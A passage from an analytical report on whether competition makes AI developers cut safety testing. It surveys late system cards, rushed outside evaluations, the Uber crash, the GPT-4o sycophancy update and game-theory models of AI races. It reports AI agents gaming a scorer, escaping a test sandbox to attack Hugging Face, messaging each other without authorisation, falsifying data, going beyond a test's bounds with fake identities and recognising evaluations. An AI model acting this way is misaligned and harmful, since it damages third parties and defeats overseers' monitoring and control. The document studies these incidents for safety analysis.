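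Anthropic may have withheld its Claude model from UK pre-release testing for reasons other than haste. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, a political motive that would have little to do with the cost of testing. Whatever the motive, UK AISI lost its chance to influence the launch. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that findings from earlier government tests had led Anthropic to change its defences, and that a later review can find problems only when it is too late to fix them before release.

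### Late and missing safety documents

When a company publishes a system card after releasing the model, customers and researchers have to take its word that it did the testing before release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, but the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8, almost three months later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier.

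Google and xAI have also been late to publish model cards, which are similar documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and released the first model card for it about three weeks later. Google called the initial release experimental and said it had already done safety testing. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later.

A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late. OpenAI published its GPT-4o document late, but even its critics agree that the tests took place before launch. A document published on time may also need changes. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on the day of release, September 3, 2026. Within three weeks, it had expanded the section on the limits of its alignment tests and corrected health results that came from a misconfigured evaluation. Public corrections are good practice, but people who decided to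 use the model on the first day had only the original card, which included some wrong health results.

### Telling efficiency from cut corners

OpenAI's defence that automation saves time is plausible. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 coding tasks in a simulation, using tasks its staff had given to earlier models. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. One person would have needed more than four years to read Astra's runs alone, at ten minutes each.

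Some testing also happens outside the weeks before a launch, so a count of days before release misses it. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that it found in earlier rounds, so it doesn't have to rediscover them. In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse as a continuing project, which OpenAI says is not tied to any one launch.

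Information from the developer can also make up for some lost testing time. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a checklist of questions about GPT-5 that OpenAI answered. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, and METR would have found it hard to learn the same things by running more tests from outside.

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, and the size of the update can't justify such a short period. A small update may need little new testing, because most of what evaluators learned about the previous version still applies. Charnock and colleagues suggest basic access for minor updates and much deeper access when a model's abilities jump. Astra was such a jump, since OpenAI judged it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its framework.

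The best evidence of cut corners is a named evaluator who reports leaving work unfinished for lack of time. If testing had merely become more efficient, evaluators would finish sooner and have no such complaint. There are several examples from 2026:

- Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time.
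- UK AISI could not complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra when the model works as an agent. It said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.
- Apollo caught Astra falsifying data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the testing period was so short.

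The details about Astra come from OpenAI's own system card. They are more credible than an anonymous complaint because OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate them. Their publication also counts in OpenAI's favour, since a company trying to hide rushed testing could have left them out.

In its other work on Astra, UK AISI had enough time to find a fault but not to find out whether it would appear in real use. The institute built a new test, a hard hacking exercise with simulated internet access that seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, for example by using fake identities to get malicious code accepted into someone else's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. But Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute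 couldn't yet tell how much this had influenced its behaviour. It was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released the model.

Even for Astra, the evidence shows only that the outside evaluators had too little time. OpenAI itself tested the model far more extensively and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. A company could give outsiders three days to test a model and still spend months testing it internally. However, outsiders can't check how good the internal testing was, and the people who complained in April 2025 included OpenAI staff.

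More testing time would not have solved every problem. Apollo's other reason for caution was that Astra showed signs of recognising the tests in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and could read its full reasoning, but still couldn't reliably measure the model's ability. METR estimated the length of task that Sol could complete half the time, but Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also warned that future models may learn to evade monitoring, and that evaluators can't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

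None of these reports identifies an accident that longer testing would have prevented. The closest evidence is the tester's recollection that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to find, and that is one person's account of an older model. The reports support the claim that developers release models before evaluators have answered questions the evaluators consider important, but how much harm this has caused is unknown.

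### The risks of speaking out

Much of this record comes from employees who took some risk by talking to journalists or outside evaluators. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to exempt staff from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public about dangers. Evaluators face restrictions too. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

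In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and spread its work across other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The news site Forkast reported that in September two OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, publicly expressed deep concern that Astra had become harder to monitor.

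Korbak and Williams gave their names, but the Washington Post's sources stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. If the same fear keeps more employees silent, a drop in complaints about rushed testing will be poor evidence that the testing has improved.

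## Accidents traced to missing knowledge or to unused safeguards

One way to find out whether skipping safety work leads to accidents is to trace accidents back to their causes, since reports of rushed testing don't show this. If nobody knew of the hazard or how to remove it, more research might have prevented the accident. If someone had a working safeguard and left it off, more research would probably have changed little.

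Four cases have useful public records: a fatal crash of an Uber test car, a ChatGPT update that flattered users, an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, and a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The questions for each case are what failed, whether people already knew of a remedy, who decided not to use it, and what pressure they were under.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash for its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

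| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, detected an unknown object that the system expected to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
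| 1.5 | The system classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | The system classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The human operator began to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

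Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the crash nine months before the NTSB finished its report. In their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. But engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

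The NTSB found, however, that the car detected something 5.6 seconds before impact but took another 4.4 seconds to recognise an emergency. Each time the system reclassified the object, it discarded the earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

By then the car was about 22 metres from her. At 43 mph it needed about 27 metres to stop within Uber's braking limit, and about 21 metres at the hardest braking that police measured on that road. Full braking could therefore have just avoided the collision, but only if it had started instantly. Uber's system waited one second, and it was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent a crash, not if it would only reduce the impact. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the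 car swerve or brake violently.

The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted a second emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and there was no way to resolve conflicting brake commands. These reasons don't involve competitors, though they don't rule out the pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. By the time Uber resumed road tests nine months later, its engineers had solved both problems by changing the radar frequency and working with Volvo to decide which system took priority.

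In Volvo's simulations, its brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top speed at which the brake could respond to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario with a real Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were probably right that the brake could have saved Herzberg's life, but the evidence about why Uber disabled it is mixed.

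Another of Uber's decisions is better evidence of commercial pressure. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, and later told investigators that this allowed it to run more test cars. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

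Uber knew that its operators used their phones, having caught 18 of them in the 11 months up to February 2018. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company also had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

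Uber also knew before the crash that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It had trained operators with motorised dummies that did this, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. After the crash, engineers changed the software to expect such pedestrians and to remember an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation, a version from September 2018 recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The engineers wrote that version knowing what had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that they could have foreseen every fault.

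### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. OpenAI tested the update's mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that malicious users might do, and the company also checked answers to questions about topics such as suicide and health. It then tried the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people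 what they want to hear. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not part of the release process.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which one change in the update also used to train the model. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If people like flattery, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, and a trial that uses the same kind of ratings gives that model a good score. Adding more users to the trial would not have solved this problem.

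Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they hadn't identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite these few people's impressions. It later said that this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI says it made the decision because users in the trial had responded well, and doesn't mention a deadline or a rival. A company explaining its own mistake might leave such things out, and pleasing users is itself a commercial aim, but this case provides no good evidence that competition cut the testing short. Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. A rule that let testers block a release because something felt wrong might have stopped this one, and OpenAI later committed to blocking launches on that kind of evidence. It also began adding sycophancy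 tests to its release process.

The problem became obvious soon after release. OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the update, then changed the model's instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began withdrawing the update completely, which took about 24 hours.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test left their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and some of its tasks may be impossible. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, found that about 700 agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They attacked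 mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

The agents gained nothing by trying to get round the scorer's check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the scorer didn't include that check.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it later concluded that the only customer assets the agents had accessed were solutions to hacking challenges, stored in five datasets. The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, as OpenAI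 acknowledged in its technical report, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The accident happened partly because OpenAI did not know about the software flaws that the agents exploited, or that the main model's bad behaviour had increased during training. Its researchers discovered the increase only afterwards, when they reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model. They found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common.

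OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that it had also intentionally run the test without the safeguards it uses for released models, to measure the models' full hacking ability. Evaluators often do this, but here it contributed to the accident. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise its surroundings in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

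The same reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because software can read a model's reasoning and alert staff without limiting what the model can do. OpenAI already used such monitors on most of its internal coding agents but not on these tests. It estimates that its August 2026 monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because by then OpenAI's investigators had used what they knew about the incident to make a monitor better at detecting such behaviour.

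People at OpenAI also missed several chances to intervene. In late May a team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 responders traced an alert from a security tool to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI took the affected system offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The leaders of the response didn't yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13.

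OpenAI did not realise until July 20 that its agents were responsible for the attack, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Forlini reports that on July 17 OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's accounts don't say that a deadline or a rival influenced these decisions. The only evidence of pressure is indirect, and it comes from how much the safeguards added later slowed OpenAI's research. In July OpenAI said that stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI described significant costs and delays to its research. It had avoided these costs and delays before the incident, but it is unclear whether anyone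 had deliberately weighed them against the risk.

The pause shows that a frontier developer can slow down without a law forcing it to, at least after a public failure. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. But he also wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences.

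### Training runs that nobody monitored

In August, OpenAI said that before the Hugging Face attack it had monitored many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which implies that it had not monitored others. This gap mattered because models can pick up bad habits during reinforcement learning, as the model behind most of the attack did.

OpenAI was already monitoring models' reasoning elsewhere in the company before the attack. Afterwards, it made this monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning runs and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools. Monitoring at this scale uses a lot of computing power that could otherwise go to research, which may explain why OpenAI hadn't done it sooner, but who made that choice is not public.

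### Ignorance, non-use or both

The GPT-4o update comes closest to an accident caused purely by missing knowledge. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the testers who felt that something was wrong couldn't say what it was. OpenAI could have acquired that knowledge, though, because its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The unmonitored training runs are a case of an unused safeguard, because OpenAI had the monitors but hadn't applied them to every run.

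In both the Uber crash and the Hugging Face attack, people had failed to foresee or fix a technical fault and had also left out a safeguard that could have worked despite the fault. A second person in the Uber car could have helped without knowing why the software mistook a pedestrian for a bicycle, and a monitor could have helped without knowing which software flaw the agents were about to exploit. Research that fixed the faults would have removed those particular dangers, but the safeguards could also have caught faults that nobody had thought of yet.

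The evidence that people left safeguards unused is much stronger than the evidence that competition made them do it. Uber's wish to run more test cars is the clearest commercial motive in the four cases, but even that doesn't show that Uber was trying to keep up with a rival.

These four cases can't show how common each cause is. Even in a random sample of four AI accidents, one case of ignorance would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. These four are also far from random, since all were investigated in detail and described publicly, and three concern one company. Other incidents stay hidden, temporarily or permanently. Kahn reports that in September 2026 evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, which the company had not disclosed.

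The choice of cases probably also makes unused safeguards look like a more common cause of accidents than they are. After almost any accident, investigators can name some safeguard that would have prevented it, even if nobody had a good reason to use it beforehand. Accidents that nobody understands are less likely to get a detailed public report. Few records exist of times when a company skipped a safeguard and nothing went wrong, so these cases can't show how much skipping one raises the risk.

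## Why competing developers skip tests they would all prefer to run

Investigations of AI accidents show that companies sometimes leave working safeguards unused, but they rarely show whether competition was the reason. Economists and other researchers have instead worked out what a sensible company would do in a race. In many of their models, each competitor cuts back on safety even though all of them would be better off if nobody did.

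### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from being first with a new kind of model. Each must decide whether to run a long safety test before release. A disaster would destroy the prize. The chance of a disaster is 2% if the winner has tested its model and 10% if it hasn't. If both developers make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but if only one skips the test, it gets to market sooner and wins 80% of the time.

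A developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning, multiplied by the chance that no disaster follows and by 100. If both developers test, each gets 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49. If only one skips testing, it gets 0.8 × 0.90 × 100 = 72 and the other gets 0.2 × 0.98 × 100 = 19.6. If both skip testing, each gets 0.5 × 0.90 × 100 = 45.

| Payoff to a developer that | if its rival tests | if its rival skips |
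|---|---|---|
| tests | 49 | 19.6 |
| skips | 72 | 45 |

Each developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. It gets 72 instead of 49 if the rival tests, and 45 instead of 19.6 if the rival skips. Both therefore skip and get 45 each, although they would have got 49 each if both had tested. The risk of disaster also rises from 2% to 10%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

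The test cuts the risk from 10% to 2%, so its efficacy is 80%, but its adoption is zero. Better research would not help. Even if the test removed the risk entirely, the payoffs for testing would rise only to 50 and 20, and both developers would still skip it.

The result depends heavily on how long the test takes. Skipping it lowers the chance that the prize survives from 98% to 90%, so a developer gains by skipping only if doing so raises its chance of winning from 50% to more than about 54%. If the test were so quick that a developer who skipped it would win only 54% of races, both developers would run it. The 80% in the example is an assumption, and the true figure will vary by market.

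### When a disaster hurts both developers

One objection is that a developer would lose much more than the prize in a disaster. The disaster could destroy its existing business or, in the worst case, kill its staff along with everyone else. Suppose each developer also loses an amount L in a disaster, no matter which of them caused it.

If the rival tests, a developer that skips testing wins 80% of the time with a 10% risk and loses 20% of the time to a rival with a 2% risk. This raises the overall risk from 2% to 8.4%. The developer gains 23 by skipping, so testing is the better choice only if L is above 23 / 0.064, or about 359. If the rival skips, the developer's own test lowers the risk only from 10% to 8.4%, and the developer gives up 25.4 by testing. Testing is then the better choice only if L is above 25.4 / 0.016, or about 1,588.

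When L is between 359 and 1,588, each developer does best by copying the other. Both testing and both skipping are therefore stable outcomes, and both developers prefer the one where they test. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help but can each catch a rabbit alone. Developers in this position will test without the threat of punishment, but only if they have good reason to believe that their rival is testing.

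*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about the race to build superintelligence. Its author assumes that the only choices are to build or pause, and that nothing bad happens if everyone pauses. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. The author says the hard part is verification and assurance.

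In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that restraint could be stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighed the advantage of moving first. Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous system anyway, a developer faces the same catastrophe whether it deploys first or second, so only the advantage of being first affects its choice. Tan attributes the difference to timing. They model a choice made before the race begins, while he models a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to speed up.

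The disagreement is about how much one developer's caution reduces the risk. In the example above, a developer's test reduces it by 6.4 percentage points if the rival tests too, but by only 1.6 points if the rival skips. In Tan's race the reduction is zero. Zero is too low when only one developer has tested its system, because the risk then depends on which of them deploys first. But Tan is right that a shared loss deters a developer much less when it expects its rival to be reckless.

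Competitors may choose loose restrictions even when they fear disaster much more than they want to win. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each competitor chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least restricted version determines the risk for everyone. A competitor that is more careful than the least careful one therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. If a small technical edge raises the chance of winning enough, all of them choose the loosest restrictions, however little they value winning compared with avoiding disaster.

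### How much safety a lead buys

The two-developer game assumes that the competitors are equally good. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams of differing ability try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

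A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. For example, an enmity of 0.4 means that a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

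s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

The formula comes from the second team's incentive to reduce its safety. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. The two values are equal when s = Δ / e. If the leader's safety were higher than that, the second team would gain by reducing its own and overtaking.

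With an enmity of 0.4 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. A lead of 0.3 raises safety to 0.75 and lowers the chance of disaster to 25%. With a lead of 0.4 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

Leaders can therefore be cautious only if they are far enough ahead. The same is true in the two-developer game. A developer that would win 90% of the time if both tested would have to raise its chance above 98% to gain from skipping tests. Its rival, which starts with a 10% chance, would gain if skipping raised that to just 11%. The weaker developer has the stronger reason to skip tests, and this limits how careful the leader can be.

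Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Learning more about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster. It can raise the risk because teams that know everyone's capabilities can see when a race is close, which is when cutting corners helps most, while teams that know nothing about their capabilities set their safety for an average race. But with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if they know each other's. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology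 races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) uses a related model and finds public information less risky than private information unless small leads decide the race. These results concern knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not knowledge that a rival has run its safety tests, which is what a cautious developer needs in a stag hunt.

### How the number of companies matters

In the table above, five teams are more dangerous than two. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company splits its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe.

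If the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry devotes a larger fraction of them to speed. Speeding up gets a company the prize earlier, and if it has rivals, it also raises its chance of winning at their expense. As a made-up example, a single company with 100 researchers might assign 40 to safety, while four companies with 25 researchers each might assign only five each, or 20 in total. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

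Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's argument is similar, but this one applies only when the industry is crowded enough. Giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI, but in a less crowded industry it can also make a catastrophe less likely, because the companies spend some of the extra money on safety.

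Polborn's earlier paper, however, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, companies are most reckless when there are two of them, and each becomes less reckless as more join. Slightly loosening its restrictions raises a company's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1) / N², where N is the number of competitors. This is 0.25 for two competitors and 0.09 for ten, so with more competitors each has less to gain from taking a little more risk. The earlier paper assumes that safety uses no resources and that only the least careful company matters, while the later one assumes that companies pay for safety out of a limited budget. The later assumption fits safety testing better, since testing uses staff and computers that could otherwise speed up development. Still, the disagreement makes it hard to say whether merging AI companies or breaking them up would make them test more.

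It is also unclear how much one company can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to more caution, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may benefit. But the rivals may slow down only partly, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

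### Restraint between companies that keep meeting

AI companies release one model after another, so a company that skips a test today may face a less careful rival next year. Suppose the two developers in the first example race repeatedly, and each keeps testing only if the other has tested in every earlier race. A developer that skips gains 23 once (72 instead of 49) and then loses 4 in every later race (45 instead of 49). It is better off testing if it expects at least six more races, which means each race must have a chance of about 85% or more of leading to another.

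This kind of restraint fails if one race settles everything, as some people expect of the race to AGI, because the loser then can't retaliate. It also fails if developers can't see whether their rivals are testing, and internal testing is hard to check from outside.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study the problem in a more realistic setting. Two profit-seeking firms continually choose how fast to develop their technology, while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. The firms can restrain each other without any government involvement, but this depends on the risk:

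- When the risk is low, both firms race.
- When it is moderate, they may race or hold back, and either pattern is stable.
- When it is high, holding back is stable and racing all the time is not.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. But in one version of the model, the firms can still race rather than wait for that research, even if safety advances almost as fast as the technology possibly could.

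Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide a new capability for a while before deploying it. The longer a firm can hide it, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to abandon restraint. This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because these firms can respond to what they see, which is impossible in a one-off race.

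AI executives' public statements are consistent with a preference for a slower race. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to want a rule that binds everyone, but so would a large company that hoped regulation would keep out newcomers, which is what critics of these proposals suspect. The statements are therefore weak evidence about motives.

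### A race for £2

In the models, competitors calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to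 the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The maximum risk matters because it helps determine whether a race is a dilemma, in which everyone would do better playing safe but unsafe play spreads anyway. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of this game in which the dilemma occurs in a middle range of risk. The range is from about 33% to 78% if unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast and the prize is within reach. The extra speed is worth the risk for everyone below that range, and safe play spreads by itself above it. The experiment's payoffs show a similar pattern. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always play safe get 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe average about 61 points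 at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels of risk. They chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, but the researchers added this group after seeing how people had behaved in the others.

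The design of the game may explain why the difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90% had no effect. A player can beat a rival who always plays safe by making a single unsafe choice. In a nine-round race, that choice carries a setback risk of only about 7% when the maximum is 60%, and 10% when it is 90%. It would raise the player's average score from 59 points to 103 in the first case and 99 in the second.

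People were also more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into a 70% chance. People may have been matching a rival's recklessness to avoid being left behind, or some pairs may simply have been more reckless than others throughout. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for such differences between pairs, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

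The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, however, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

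A game with a £2 prize can show that people will take a risk to beat a rival even when both would do better by playing safe, but not how often companies do the same. An AI company has far more at stake, along with lawyers, safety staff and a reputation to protect, and these could make it more or less careful. The game also left out harm to other people, since a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. AI models are poor substitutes for human players in such experiments. When leading language models played versions of the same race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), they followed more extreme strategies than people did.

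The experiment also can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant had a rival. Some might have chosen the faster option even when playing alone, since it also paid more in each round. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare these players with others who faced the same risks and rewards but had no rival.

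## The alignment tax and how much of it developers will pay

Both companies in the two-developer race skip a useful test because running it would reduce their chance of winning too much. They might run a test that reduced it less, and researchers can lower the sacrifices that safety requires without help from a court or a legislature. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a model safe. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and credits Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, with popularising the term. According to an entry on the EA Forum, Christiano distinguished between getting developers to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and doing research that lowers it.

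### Performance, money and time

An AI system can lose to its rivals because it is worse at the job, costs more or arrives later, a distinction that Kokotajlo (2020) drew in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the tax in much the same way in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the time ChatGPT appeared:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with a model that nobody has aligned.
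- A development tax is the extra spending on researchers, computing and human feedback.
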